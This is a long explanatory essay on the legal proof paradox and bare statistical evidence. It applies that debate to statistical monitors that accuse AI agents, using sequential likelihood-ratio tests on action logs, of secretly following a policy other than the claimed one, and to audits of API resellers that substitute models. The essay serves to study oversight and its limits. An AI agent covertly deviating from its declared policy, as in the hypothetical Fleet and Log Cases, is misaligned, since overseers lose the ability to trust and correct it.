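# Bare statistical evidence and the accusation of AI agents from the likelihood of their logged actions

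## Why a high probability may not be enough to hold someone liable

Bare statistical evidence supports a finding against someone only through a statistic about a group they belong to. Suppose a bus injures a pedestrian and drives off, and all anyone can establish is that one company owns 80 percent of the buses in town. The chance that one of the company's buses caused the injury is then 80 percent. Courts have mostly refused to hold a company liable on such evidence, but they will hold it liable on the word of one eyewitness, who may well be right less than 80 percent of the time. Lawyers and philosophers call this the proof paradox.

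The modern debate began in American law reviews around 1970, and Cohen (1977) brought it into philosophy in *The Probable and the Provable*. In *Recent work on the proof paradox*, Ross gives DNA evidence as a practical reason to care about it. When the police find a suspect by searching a database for a crime-scene profile, the estimated chance of a coincidental match may be the only evidence linking that person to the crime. A similar question comes up when someone accuses an AI agent of departing from its own rules on the grounds that its recorded actions would have been improbable if it had followed them.

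### Standards of proof, and the numbers behind them

A standard of proof sets how strongly a party must prove a claim to win. American courts use three, which are, from lowest to highest, preponderance of the evidence, clear and convincing evidence, and proof beyond a reasonable doubt (Pardo 2026, *Legal Epistemology and Legal Proof*). Preponderance, which English lawyers call the balance of probabilities, is the default in civil suits, where one party typically wants money from another. The US Supreme Court defended that default in E.M.D. Sales v. Carrera (2025), reasoning that it lets the two sides share the risk of error about equally. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt.

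None of these phrases contains a number, though judges have come close to giving one. Smith, in *When Does Evidence Suffice for Conviction?*, quotes a 1947 ruling by the English judge Denning, who held that a civil claimant succeeds if the tribunal can say "We think it more probable than not". In a criminal case, Denning required "a high degree of probability", but not certainty.

Legal probabilists read every standard of proof as a threshold of probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) gives typical thresholds of just above 50 percent for preponderance, about 75 to 80 percent for the middle standard, and perhaps 95 percent for criminal guilt. Ross puts the criminal figure nearer 90 percent. One argument for such thresholds is that any court will sometimes err, so it should choose the verdict with the lower expected harm, which is the harm of a mistake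 multiplied by its probability. It should then find against the defendant when the odds of guilt (the probability of guilt divided by the probability of innocence) exceed the harm of condemning an innocent party divided by the harm of clearing a guilty one. In a civil suit the two mistakes are about equally bad, so that ratio is one and the threshold is 50 percent. If convicting an innocent person is nine times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, the threshold rises to 90 percent.

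On this reading it is hard to see what the bus company has to complain about. Eighty percent is more than fifty.

Pardo rejects the reading. He and the evidence scholar Ronald Allen hold that preponderance depends on which side better explains the events and the evidence, and that the higher standards require more than a better explanation. If they are right, the law never required a high probability. Someone would still have to say why "it was probably theirs, since most buses are" is such a poor explanation, and that is close to the original question.

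### Three cases and their witnesses

The bus case comes from Tribe (1971), in *Trial by Mathematics*, a critique of the use of explicit probabilities in trials. A blue bus negligently runs the plaintiff down, and the plaintiff can prove that the defendant operates four-fifths of all the blue buses in town. Tribe asked what effect, if any, this proof should have. The case is based on a 1945 Massachusetts decision, Smith v. Rapid Transit, and Tribe was already calling it a "famous chestnut". It is now called Blue Bus, and the defendant's share varies between 70 and 90 percent depending on the author.

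*Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, 2012) compares a bus company's 70 percent market share with the testimony of a witness who identifies the bus as the company's and is about 70 percent reliable. Of every hundred buses she would identify as the company's in similar conditions, about thirty belong to someone else. The probability that she is right about this bus is therefore about 70 percent, the same as the probability based on market share. Yet a court will accept her testimony but not the market share. Fratantonio's *Evidence, Risk, and Proof Paradoxes* compares a 90 percent market share with a witness who is 70 percent reliable. A court that follows the usual practice then prefers evidence with a 30 percent risk of error to evidence with a 10 percent risk.

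In Cohen's own case, Gatecrasher, the organizers of a rodeo count 1,000 people in the seats and agree that 499 of them paid. They issued no tickets, and nobody can testify whether a spectator called A paid or climbed over the fence. The probability that A did not pay is 0.501, which is enough for a civil judgment if the threshold is one half. Cohen thought it manifestly unjust that A should lose when there was a 0.499 probability that A had paid. Cohen also noticed that the same argument would work against every other spectator, so the organizers could sue them all one by one and collect 1,000 admissions while admitting that they had already received 499.

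A statistician might answer that the organizers should recover about half the ticket price from each spectator, which adds up to roughly what they are owed. Schauer's draft chapter *A Ride on the Blue Bus* (2001) considers this remedy and observes that courts generally do not award damages in proportion to probability. Claimants recover everything if they prove their case to more than 50 percent, and otherwise nothing. Part of the discomfort in these cases may come from this all-or-nothing approach.

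Gatecrasher has a weakness as an example, because the rodeo pair gives hardly any contrast when the probabilities are equal. A steward who says she saw A on the fence, but who is right only 50.1 percent of the time, would persuade nobody who knew that figure. Smith's variant avoids this problem. During a riot, 100 people walk out of an electronics store with televisions, but the till records only one sale, with no receipt. The police stop Joe, who is carrying one of the televisions. The probability that he is a thief is 99 percent, but Smith thinks convicting him on this evidence would seriously wrong him. In a second version, looters take only one television, a witness identifies Joe, and the police find him with it. Most people would be readier to convict, though few, if asked, would put the probability of guilt as high as 99 percent, since the witness could be lying or someone could have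 planted the television.

The criminal example philosophers use most is Prisoners, which derives from a 1979 article by the Harvard law professor Charles Nesson. In Harvard's *Prison Yard*, a problem for students of evidence, one guard is in an enclosed yard with 25 identically dressed prisoners. The guard trips and knocks himself out. One prisoner breaks away and hides in a shed, and the other 24 kill the guard. A distant witness sees this but cannot tell the prisoners apart, and the man from the shed later mixes with the rest. The prosecutor indicts one of the 25. The probability that he is guilty is 24 in 25, or 96 percent. (Later authors usually tell the story with 100 prisoners and 99 killers.) Shaviro (1989), in *Statistical-Probability Evidence and the Appearance of Justice*, compares this case with an eyewitness identification that also leaves the probability of guilt at 96 percent,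 and grants that a jury might be less reluctant to convict on the identification.

Suppose a second prisoner in the student problem testifies that he was the one in the shed. His testimony can raise the 96 percent probability of the defendant's guilt by at most four points, and he has a strong reason to lie. In a passage that Harvard's *Prison Yard (1979)* reproduces, Nesson found it odd that courts would throw out the "starkly numerical case" yet let a jury hear one that rests on such self-serving testimony. Nesson added that even a case with only two prisoners in the yard might reach a jury if the prosecutor had some further evidence to distinguish the defendant from the other man.

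How much these examples show is open to dispute. Schauer (2021), in *Statistical Evidence and the Problem of Specification*, objects that Gatecrasher and Prisoners don't specify which act the defendant is supposed to have committed. Real courts begin with a particular act, such as one entry over the fence at one moment or one knife wound, and ask whether this defendant did it. The chance that a given spectator made a given fraudulent entry is one in a thousand, which nobody would expect to be enough for liability. The objection has some force against Gatecrasher, but less against Prisoners if taking part in the killing is a definite enough charge. Schauer allows that it doesn't apply to Blue Bus, because there the accident is fully specified and only the owner of the bus is in doubt.

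Lawyers often say that the witness offers "individualized" evidence and the market share does not. The word is a convenient label for evidence that seems to bear on this particular party and event, but Enoch and colleagues warn that renaming the problem does not solve it. The market share does indicate something about the company, and the witness's credibility depends on how often people like her are right about such things. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, all evidence arguably places the defendant in some class, even if it is only the class of people with a certain face. Ross, in *Legal Proof and Statistical Conjunctions*, also finds no settled account of what makes evidence "merely statistical", and quotes two of the leading contributors as willing, if necessary, to settle for knowing it when they see it.

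There may be no morally relevant difference between statistical evidence and other evidence. Shaviro examined five moral arguments for refusing to act on statistics and concluded that they all reflect a wish to keep the risk of error out of sight. In a statistical case, that risk is explicit, at four percent for example. Eyewitness testimony can also be wrong, but nobody puts a number on the risk. Shaviro called the courts' attitude "squeamishness rather than coherent morality". Few writers have gone that far, and most of the literature tries to justify the distinction. But anyone who offers an account of what statistics lack has to show that it identifies more than people's discomfort with an explicit risk of error.

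### Bayes' theorem, and a mistake that is not this one

Bayes' theorem says how evidence should change a probability. Its simplest form uses odds:

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

The prior odds are the odds of the accusation before the evidence comes in, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the accusation is true, divided by its probability if the accusation is false.

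The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which an expert testifies that the defendant's blood matches a stain at the scene, and that 5 percent of unrelated people would match by chance. The person who left the stain would certainly match, so the likelihood ratio is 1 divided by 0.05, or 20. Suppose the other facts of the case gave the defendant a 1 percent chance of being the source, which is odds of 1 to 99. Multiplying by 20 gives odds of 20 to 99, which is a probability of 20 in 119, or about 17 percent.

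The proof paradox differs from base-rate neglect, a common and serious error in which people ignore how improbable an accusation was to begin with. For example, people who hear "only 5 percent would match by chance" tend to conclude that the defendant is 95 percent likely to be the source. In Blue Bus, the base rate is all of the evidence, so nobody has neglected it. In Prisoners, the 96 percent is already a posterior probability, so it already accounts for the base rate. The accuser has calculated the probability correctly in both cases, yet the defendant still seems to have a grievance.

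The puzzle is whether a high posterior probability, taken as given, is enough to hold someone liable. This differs from admissibility, which concerns whether a court should consider the statistics at all. A judge could let the jury hear the market share and still rule that it is not enough on its own to establish liability.

### The lottery ticket and the newspaper

Enoch and colleagues use a pair of lottery cases to argue that the problem with bare statistical evidence extends beyond courts. In the first, you hold one ticket in a lottery, with a one in a million chance of winning. The draw has taken place, but you haven't heard the result. You may be very confident that you lost, and you may bet on it at steep odds, but most people would say that you don't know it. In the second, your ticket had a better chance, perhaps one in a thousand, but you look up the winning numbers in the newspaper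 and yours aren't there. Newspapers sometimes contain misprints, so suppose that the chance that you won, given the original odds and the possibility of a misprint, is again one in a million. Here most people would say that you do know you lost, and it is hard to deny this without also denying that we can learn anything from newspapers.

The probabilities are the same, and no judge or jury is involved. Smith makes a similar point with the looted televisions. Suppose you have nothing to do with any prosecution, but you tell Joe's family and employer that he is a thief, based only on the 99 in 100 chance. Smith thinks that you would wrong Joe by doing this, and even by privately believing that he is a thief. You could fairly believe that Joe is very probably a thief, but that probability doesn't justify concluding that he is one.

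Enoch and colleagues distinguish epistemic answers to the puzzle, which try to show that statistics are worse grounds for belief than equally probable testimony, from practical ones, which attribute the difference to incentives, administrative costs and other consequences of what courts do. A practical answer would probably apply only to law, so if people feel the same unease about lottery tickets and gossip, that counts in favour of an epistemic answer.

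The lottery pair is good evidence that probability leaves out something people care about, but weaker evidence that the same thing is missing in court cases like Blue Bus. Fratantonio points out that opinion is more divided about the lottery than about the bus. Many philosophers deny that you know your ticket lost, but some of them think you may justifiably believe it. A survey experiment by Ebert, Smith and Durbach found that people were more willing to call the belief justified when the lottery was large, but found no such effect for knowledge. Fratantonio adds that the lottery case is about whether a belief is in good standing, whereas Blue Bus is about whether a verdict is just, and it would be a little surprising if one standard governed both.

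### Two accusations of equal probability

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that takes actions towards a goal with little supervision, such as placing orders, sending messages or editing files. Its policy is the rule that gives the probability of each possible action in each situation. A policy is stochastic when some of those probabilities lie between zero and one, so the agent may act differently in the same situation. An action log records the situations the agent met and what it did in them. The claimed policy is the one that whoever runs the agent says it follows. An accuser may say that the agent followed an alternative policy, and acting on any policy other than the claimed one is a deviation. If the claimed policy is stochastic, a single action rarely refutes the claim, because most actions have at least some chance under that policy. The accuser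 therefore has to argue from how improbable the log would be if the agent had followed the claimed policy.

This section and later ones use two invented accusations as test cases. They also apply the legal and philosophical accounts to AI logs, and those applications are this reference's own reasoning unless a source is named.

In the Log Case, a purchasing agent chooses between suppliers. Its claimed policy picks supplier B with probability 0.10, but the accuser says the agent followed an alternative policy that picks B with probability 0.30. The log covers 100 independent choices, meaning that no choice affected the chances in any other. The agent picked B in 22 of them, compared with an expected count of about 10 under the claimed policy and about 30 under the alternative. The likelihood ratio, calculated in the next section, is about 96 in favour of the accusation. If the accusation had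 a prior probability of 10 percent, or odds of 1 to 9, the posterior odds are 96 to 9 and the posterior probability is 91 percent.

In the Fleet Case, an operator runs 100 copies of an agent. Everyone agrees that 91 of them run an altered policy, but no evidence shows which ones. The accuser picks one copy, which has no log, and charges it with running the altered policy. The probability that the charge is true is again 91 percent.

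Both figures are well above the civil threshold, and both would just pass a criminal threshold of 90 percent. The Fleet Case has the same structure as Prisoners, with different numbers, and Cohen's objection about the rodeo applies to it too. Any justification for charging this copy would equally justify charging all 100, even though nine of those charges are known to be false.

The Log Case is harder to classify. In its favour, the evidence consists of choices that this agent made. Had the agent picked B ten times, the same calculation would have counted in its defence, whereas nothing the accused copy did could have affected the charge in the Fleet Case. In this respect the log somewhat resembles the witness, who would probably have said something else had she seen a different bus. But the accusation is as purely numerical as the one in Nesson's prison yard. Nobody saw the agent consult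 the wrong policy. The evidence is two sets of probabilities and a count, and an agent that followed its claimed policy could have produced the same count by chance. Also, if the accuser took the 10 percent prior from a survey in which one similar agent in ten had an altered policy, then the Log Case relies on a group share too, and the 91 percent posterior depends on that share as much as on the log.

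## How an AI agent is accused from the probabilities of its logged actions

The accuser in the Log Case compares the claimed policy with the alternative by asking how probable each makes the agent's recorded choices. Statisticians have made sequential comparisons of this kind since Abraham Wald's work in the 1940s. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Anytime Detection of Strategic Deviations in Multi-Agent Systems*, extend Wald's method to agents that act repeatedly in a changing environment, for uses such as checking that trading programs keep to their risk policies.

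### One action at a time

Suppose the agent is in situation s and takes action a. Write π(a | s) for the probability of that action under the claimed policy, and π¹(a | s) for its probability under the alternative. For each action, Gauthier and colleagues compute the ratio

E = π¹(a | s) / π(a | s)

In the Log Case, a pick of supplier B has a ratio of 0.30/0.10, or 3. A pick of any other supplier has a ratio of 0.70/0.90, or about 0.78. The accuser multiplies these ratios together as the log grows. The product starts at 1, triples with each pick of B and falls by about a fifth with each pick of another supplier. The accuser sets a threshold b in advance and accuses the agent if the product ever reaches it.

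The method works because the ratio has an expected value of 1 when the agent is compliant, meaning that it follows its claimed policy. Each action then occurs with probability π and has a ratio of π¹/π, so it contributes π × π¹/π = π¹ to the average, and these contributions sum to 1 over all possible actions. In the Log Case, 0.10 × 3 + 0.90 × (0.70/0.90) = 0.30 + 0.70 = 1. This holds at every step, whatever the agent did before, so the running product also has an expected value of 1, however long the log becomes.

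The product is like the wealth of a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets on the alternative policy, at odds that are fair if the agent is compliant. *Bits per Spike as a Betting Game* (2026) makes the same comparison for a similar test in neuroscience. If the agent is compliant, the chance that the product ever reaches b is at most 1/b, a result known as Ville's inequality (1939). For example, the gambler's chance of ever reaching 20 dollars is at most one in twenty. If it were higher, the gambler could plan to stop at 20 dollars and come out ahead on average, which is impossible at fair odds.

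The accuser can therefore check the log after every action and stop at any time, while still limiting the false-alarm rate (the probability of accusing an agent that followed its claimed policy). Repeating an ordinary fixed-sample test after every action does not limit this rate in the same way. Gauthier and colleagues liken it to p-hacking, in which a researcher reruns an analysis until something looks significant. If the accuser watches n agents, the chances of error add up, and the probability that at least one compliant agent ever reaches b is at most n/b.

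How quickly the test catches a real deviation depends on how different the two policies are. Gauthier and colleagues show that, under some regularity conditions, the expected number of actions before the product reaches b is at most

(log b + C) / KL

Here KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average amount one action adds to the logarithm of the product when the agent follows the alternative policy. C is the largest change one action can make to that logarithm. For the Log Case with a threshold of 20, KL is about 0.154 and the bound is about 27 choices.

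Gauthier and colleagues tried the method in two simulated games. In the first, an attacker on a five-by-four grid tries to reach a goal past an unreliable defender. The claimed policy was an equilibrium strategy, and the deviation mixed in a share ε of timid play. Detection times grew in proportion to 1/ε², so a deviation half as large took about four times as long to catch. In the second game, a predator on a ten-by-ten grid was supposed to wander at random but chased its prey part of the time. The monitor did not know how often, so it averaged the products for a range of possible values, which preserves the false-alarm guarantee. Detection times followed the same 1/ε² pattern. These conditions favour the test, because the researchers wrote the claimed policies themselves and knew every probability in them. They list the need for that knowledge as a limitation.

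### The Log Case in full

The log contains 22 picks of B and 78 other choices, so the final product is

(0.30/0.10)^22 × (0.70/0.90)^78 ≈ 96

The first factor is about 31 billion and the second about 3 billionths, which makes their product sensitive to small changes in the count. Replacing one pick of B with a pick of another supplier divides the product by almost four. The product would have been 25 with 21 picks of B and 6.5 with 20. Eighteen or fewer picks would have favoured the agent, and ten, the number expected from a compliant agent, would have favoured it by more than 100,000 to 1.

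Suppose the accuser had set a threshold of 20. Ville's inequality then caps the false-alarm rate at 5 percent, even if the monitoring never ends. Now suppose that the accuser looks only once, after exactly 100 choices. The product is at least 20 if the agent has picked B 21 times or more, and a compliant agent does that in only about 0.08 percent of logs. (An agent on the alternative policy does it about 98 percent of the time.)

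The 5 percent is some sixty times the 0.08 percent, at the same threshold, because it covers every moment from the first choice onwards, while the 0.08 percent is the chance that the product stands at 20 or more at one particular moment. Three picks of B at the start bring the product to 27. A compliant agent starts that way once in a thousand logs, so the chance of a false alarm is already 0.1 percent by the third choice. Most of these agents would then pick B about a tenth of the time, and by the hundredth choice the product would typically have dropped to around 1 in 2,000. An accuser who watched continuously would have accused them at the third choice, even though the log would typically have become strong evidence of compliance by the hundredth.

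The 5 percent is also only an upper bound. A pick of B triples the product, so the product tends to overshoot 20 and can be as high as 60 when the accuser stops. Under unlimited monitoring, the actual rate is therefore between 1/60 and 1/20, or between 1.7 and 5 percent.

The threshold also depends on how many agents the accuser was watching. With 100 agents, a 5 percent ceiling requires a threshold of 2,000, so a ratio of 96 is far too low, though it would be enough with four agents.

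### Every long log is improbable

A log's improbability under the claimed policy proves nothing without an alternative policy to compare it with. Under the claimed policy, this exact sequence of 100 choices had a probability of 0.10^22 × 0.90^78, or about 3 in 10^26. But every possible sequence is improbable under that policy. Any particular sequence with ten picks of B, the expected number, has a probability of about 8 in 10^15, and even the most probable sequence, with no B in it, would turn up only once in about 38,000 logs. The actual log was also improbable under the alternative policy, at about 3 in 10^24. It counts against the agent because that probability is 96 times its probability under the claimed policy.

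A common remedy is to calculate the probability, under the claimed policy, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. This probability is the p-value, and researchers conventionally call a result significant if its p-value is below 5 percent. In 100 choices, 16 picks of B would be significant, because a compliant agent makes 16 or more only about 4 percent of the time. Yet 16 picks are 34 times more probable under the claimed policy than under the alternative. An accuser who relied on the p-value would therefore charge the agent with following the alternative policy on evidence that favours the claimed one.

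The likelihood ratio can also mislead, because it compares only two policies. If the agent had never picked B, the ratio would have overwhelmingly favored the compliant policy, even though a compliant agent would almost never produce such a log. A third policy, "never buy from B", would explain the log far better than either of the two.

### What the ratio does to the prior

The 91 percent in the Log Case depends on its 10 percent prior. With a prior of 1 percent, the same ratio gives odds of 96 to 99, or a probability of 49 percent. If one agent in a thousand deviates, the probability falls to about 9 percent. To pass a criminal threshold of 90 percent, the accuser needs a prior of at least about 8.5 percent.

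Even with a cap on false alarms, the accuser needs a prior to judge how likely it is that an accused agent deviated. Suppose one agent in a fleet of 1,000 deviates, and the accuser tests every agent at a threshold of 20. The cap allows up to about 50 false accusations on average, while at most one accusation can be correct.

### Audits of model providers

People already make similar accusations against companies that sell access to language models. Customers often use a model through an API, which lets their own software send it requests, and they pay according to the model's name. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) uses the term "model substitution" for a provider secretly running a different model from the one it advertises and bills for. The customer usually has only the returned text to judge whether this has happened.

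In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) audited "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, including in places where the developers don't offer access. They found 17 such services in use across 187 academic papers, and tested eight models on each of three services, for a total of 24 endpoints. Their main tool, LLMmap, sends chosen questions to an endpoint and measures how much the answers differ from those of known models. For 11 of the 24 endpoints, the closest match was not the model on sale. At two of the three services, the answers of the supposed GPT-5 most resembled those of GLM-4-9B, a small open model.

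Zhang and colleagues measured the method's error rates on six endpoints of their own, three honest and three with a substitute model. The method failed the honest endpoints in 3 percent of trials and passed the others in 5 percent. Taken at face value, these rates give a failed test a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.03, or about 32, which would raise a prior probability of substitution from 10 percent to 78 percent. They also imply that 24 honest endpoints would produce about one failure, not 11. A second method, which tests whether two sets of answers come from the same distribution, also rejected a majority of the comparisons they ran. Its false alarm rate on the known endpoints was 4.67 percent.

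Chance alone is therefore a poor explanation for the failures, though some of them are odd. One endpoint sold as GPT-5-mini matched the full GPT-5, and one sold as GPT-4o-mini matched GPT-4o. A provider trying to save money would be unlikely to swap in a more expensive model, so the tool may have confused closely related models. Zhang and colleagues say that a match supports a conclusion about which model is running but doesn't prove it, and that a mismatch doesn't establish what the operator intended. Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026) used different probes in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* and also reported undisclosed substitutions among ten commercial resellers.

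Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, come closer to the Log Case because they work directly with probabilities under the advertised model. They run that model on their own machines and calculate how surprising each of the provider's answers would be if the model had written it. After adjusting for temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is, they count the answers that are still more than three standard deviations too surprising, and flag the provider if there are too many. On 26 endpoints that they classed as honest, with 200 requests per audit, the false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9 percent. They also simulated providers who answer a tenth of requests with another model. The audit detected these providers at least 69 percent of the time in 13 of 16 settings, but almost never in one setting where the substitute was the previous release of the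 same model.

This audit doesn't specify an alternative policy. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) also proposes a test without one, which compares the hypothesis that "the two models behave identically" against any difference between them. Such a test suits a customer who only wants to know whether the service matches the advertisement. It is a weaker basis for an accusation, because a positive result doesn't show what the provider did instead, and an innocent difference can trigger it as easily as a dishonest one.

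### What the number takes for granted

The calculation assumes that the accuser knows the claimed policy's probabilities, and the audits show how easily that assumption fails. Many providers legitimately apply penalties that discourage a model from repeating itself. When Mei and colleagues left these penalties out of their list of honest configurations, their audit flagged the model developer's own service 26.9 percent of the time in one setting. Similarly, the developer of the Kimi models reports in *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* that it investigated anomalous benchmark scores from users and traced a significant portion of them to misused sampling settings.

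The Log Case is just as fragile. If a compliant agent really picks B 15 percent of the time instead of 10, the ratio falls from 96 to 1.1, and the log is almost worthless as evidence. An accuser who estimated the 10 percent from 100 trial runs could not rule this out, because that estimate has a standard error of three percentage points.

Somebody usually has to measure these probabilities for a purchasing agent built on a language model, because nobody wrote them down. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) did so in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* by sending shopping agents to a mock online store. Claude Sonnet 4 chose one fitness watch 45 percent of the time, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose it about 25 percent of the time. All three favoured products in the top row of the page. If an operator measured the 10 percent while B was in the bottom row, a new page layout could raise the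 figure without any change in the agent's policy. Allouah and colleagues also found that when Gemini 2.5 Flash moved from preview to official release, its preference switched from the bottom row to the top. Such an update does change the agent's policy, perhaps without the operator knowing.

The accuser must also fix the alternative policy before seeing the log. Someone who noticed the 22 picks and then proposed an alternative of 0.22 would get a ratio of 485. Someone could even propose a policy that produces this exact sequence with certainty, for a ratio of about 4 × 10^25, and could do the same to any agent with any log. When the alternative is chosen after seeing the log, the ratio for a compliant agent no longer averages 1, and Ville's inequality doesn't apply. An accuser who doesn't know the alternative can average the ratios for several candidates chosen beforehand, as the monitor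 did in the predator game. For candidates of 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40 with equal weight, the ratios are about 429, 96 and 0.3, and their average of 175 can validly be compared with the threshold.

Finally, the model of how the choices depend on one another has to be right. The formula lets the probabilities vary with the situation, so it can handle an agent that reacts to prices or stock levels, as long as the log records them. It gives the wrong result when the agent's choices are linked in a way that the written policy leaves out. Suppose the agent chooses a supplier once for every two orders and uses it for both. The 100 choices are then only 50, with 11 picks of B, and the ratio falls from 96 to its square root, a little under 10. The probability of deviation drops from 91 percent to 52. An accuser can look for such repetition if the log records the order of the choices and not just the totals.

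## How courts and experimental subjects treat statistics alone

American judges have said for more than a century that better-than-even odds do not prove a fact. But the cases writers cite for this rarely involved any statistics, and courts have often accepted evidence much like a bare statistic about a group. Subjects who judge invented cases in psychology experiments have been more consistently reluctant to rely on statistics alone, though it is less clear what they object to.

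### The chances and "actual belief"

In 1899 a train killed Edwin Day as he drove a hay cart over a railroad crossing in Maine. To win damages, his estate had to prove that he had been careful, but no witness had seen him look or listen for trains. The estate argued that he must have noticed a railroad hand-car going along the track shortly before and concluded that no train could be close. A jury found for the estate, but the state's highest court set the verdict aside. In *Day v. Boston & Maine Railroad*, Emery (1902) granted that it might be probable that Day noticed the hand-car, but wrote that such "quantitative probability" is only the greater chance, which isn't evidence.

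Emery gave the example of a throw of dice. A result lower than sixes is more probable, but in Emery's view the "slightest real evidence" of sixes would outweigh that probability. This is wrong as a rule for weighing evidence. With a single die, the odds against a six are 5 to 1. Suppose somebody catches a poor glimpse of the die and reports a six, and that such a report is 1.5 times as likely if the die shows a six as if it doesn't. The odds against a six are then 5 to 1.5, so the probability of a six is about 23 percent, but Emery would apparently still find that a six came up.

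The best-known statement of the rule comes from *Sargent v. Massachusetts Accident Co* (Lummus, 1940). Upham Sargent, an experienced traveller, set off alone in September 1934 to take a kayak down the Nottaway River in Canada, and nobody saw him again. His body was never found, but his paddle turned up beside a whirlpool and part of the kayak under rocks. The insurer refused to pay out on his accident policy. Lummus wrote that it is not enough if "mathematically the chances somewhat favor a proposition". His example was that a court can't find that an undescribed car is coloured just because most of that year's cars are coloured and not black. He said the evidence must produce "actual belief" in the mind of the tribunal, even if some doubts remain. A majority of the court held that a jury could believe that Sargent had drowned, and the claimant won.

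Part of the evidence for this was a geologist's opinion that nobody could take a loaded kayak down that river without drowning. That opinion was a generalization about a class of people, and it applied to Sargent because he belonged to the class. So Lummus didn't object to every inference from a group to one of its members. The paddle and the broken boat presumably made the difference, though Lummus didn't explain why.

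Five years later the same court quoted this passage in the case behind Blue Bus. At about one in the morning, a bus that Betty Smith could describe only as a "great big, long, wide affair" forced her car into a parked one. Rapid Transit held the only franchise for a bus line on that street. One of its buses was scheduled to leave at 12:45 for a half-hour trip, so it could well have been on the road. Spalding (1945), in *Smith v. Rapid Transit Inc*, upheld the trial judge's directed verdict for the company, because a private or chartered bus might have been using the street and the chances at most "perhaps" somewhat favoured Smith's claim.

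Tribe invented the 80 percent share that made the case famous. Nobody told the court how many chartered buses used the street at night, and nobody could have calculated a probability from a franchise and a timetable. Allen and Smiciklas (2022), in *The Law's Aversion to Naked Statistics and Other Mistakes*, add that the relevant market included all buses and anything that could be mistaken for one in the dark, not just commercial buses. They regard Smith as an insignificant case that philosophers have turned into a doctrine.

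The "actual belief" test doesn't settle the proof paradox either. Under the test, a judge finds against the defendant if the evidence has convinced her, but the paradox is about whether a high probability ought to convince her. A judge who came to believe in the Log Case that the agent had deviated would satisfy Lummus's test. So would a judge who came to believe the same of the copy in the Fleet Case, unless something makes that belief improper.

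### Bad numbers

*People v. Collins* did involve explicit probabilities. In 1964 somebody knocked a woman down in a Los Angeles alley and took her purse. Witnesses described a blonde woman with a ponytail who left in a yellow car driven by a Black man with a beard and mustache. Malcolm and Janet Collins fit the description, but the witnesses' identifications of them were weak, so the prosecutor called a mathematics instructor to explain that the probability of several independent events all occurring is the product of their probabilities. The prosecutor then supplied the probabilities himself. He supposed that one car in ten is partly yellow, one man in four has a mustache, one Black man in ten has a beard, one woman in ten wears a ponytail, one woman in three is blonde, and one car in a thousand carries an interracial couple. Multiplying these gives 1 in 12 million, and the jury convicted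 both defendants.

The California Supreme Court reversed Malcolm's conviction in *People v. Collins* (Sullivan, 1968). The prosecution had offered no evidence for any of the six figures, and none that the traits were independent. Bearded men usually have mustaches too. If they always did, the two traits together would contribute a factor of 1 in 10, not 1 in 40, and the result would be 1 in 3 million.

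Sullivan's other objection would apply even if the arithmetic were right. The prosecution's figure is the chance that a random couple would match the description, not the chance that the Collinses were innocent. Sullivan calculated that, by the prosecution's own numbers, the probability that at least one other couple matched was over 40 percent. This result follows if 12 million couples might have been in the area, so that on average one would match. The probability of no match is then about 37 percent, of exactly one match 37 percent, and of more than one 26 percent. At least one couple did match, so the probability of a second is 26 out of 63, or about 42 percent. This result also depends on the assumed number of couples, and with two million it would be about 8 percent.

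Collins gives little support for rejecting statistical evidence as such. Sullivan saw "no inherent incompatibility" between law and mathematics, and Allen and Smiciklas report that courts in other states cite the decision almost entirely for the point that statistics need reliable data and careful presentation. The case is still a good warning about logs, because an accuser who guesses the claimed policy's probabilities, or who multiplies ratios for linked choices as if they were independent, repeats one of the prosecutor's two mistakes.

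The English prosecution of Sally Clark is a closer parallel. *Lessons in Mathematics* (Niall, 2025), an address by the Chief Justice of Victoria, discusses it alongside Collins. Two of Clark's infant sons had died, and an expert witness put the chance of two sudden infant deaths in such a family at 1 in 73 million. He had squared 1 in 8,543, as though the first death had no bearing on the risk of a second. A jury convicted Clark of murder in 1999, and an appeal court quashed the convictions in 2003 after new medical evidence emerged. The Royal Statistical Society had objected to the squaring and warned that people easily misread such figures. Two murders in one family are also very rare, so the jury needed to know how the two explanations compared. An accuser who relies only on a log's improbability under the claimed policy makes the same error of leaving out that comparison.

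Statistical monitoring can also go wrong when its baseline doesn't fit the person it monitors. After the English doctor Harold Shipman turned out to have murdered at least 215 patients, the statistician David Spiegelhalter and others adapted Wald's sequential test, from which the log test described above derives, to watch for unusual death rates. Niall recounts that a pilot system flagged a family doctor with a higher mortality rate than Shipman's. That rate was improbable for an average doctor, but he worked in a seaside town full of retirement homes and took care to let his patients die at home rather than in hospital.

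### Other people's conduct and the defendant's own

Charles Shonubi landed at a New York airport in 1991 with 103 balloons of heroin in his digestive tract. A chemist weighed the contents of four balloons and, from these, estimated the total at 427.4 grams. The sentencing judge, Jack Weinstein, found that Shonubi had made seven earlier smuggling trips, multiplied 427.4 by eight, and sentenced him for 3,419.2 grams. The appeals court sent the case back because its precedents required "specific evidence" of the amounts carried on the earlier trips.

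Weinstein responded by holding an elaborate statistical hearing on the sentence. The government produced records of 117 other Nigerian couriers caught at the same airport over the same period. Its expert had a computer draw seven of them at random and add up their loads, repeating this 100,000 times, and concluded that there was a 75 percent probability that Shonubi had carried more than 2,712.6 grams on the earlier trips. Weinstein settled on a total of between 1,000 and 3,000 grams and imposed the same 151 months as before. *United States v. Shonubi* (Newman, 1997) overturned the sentence again because the court wanted evidence of what Shonubi himself had done, and the records covered only other couriers. The court limited the basis for the sentence to the 427.4 grams from the night of the arrest.

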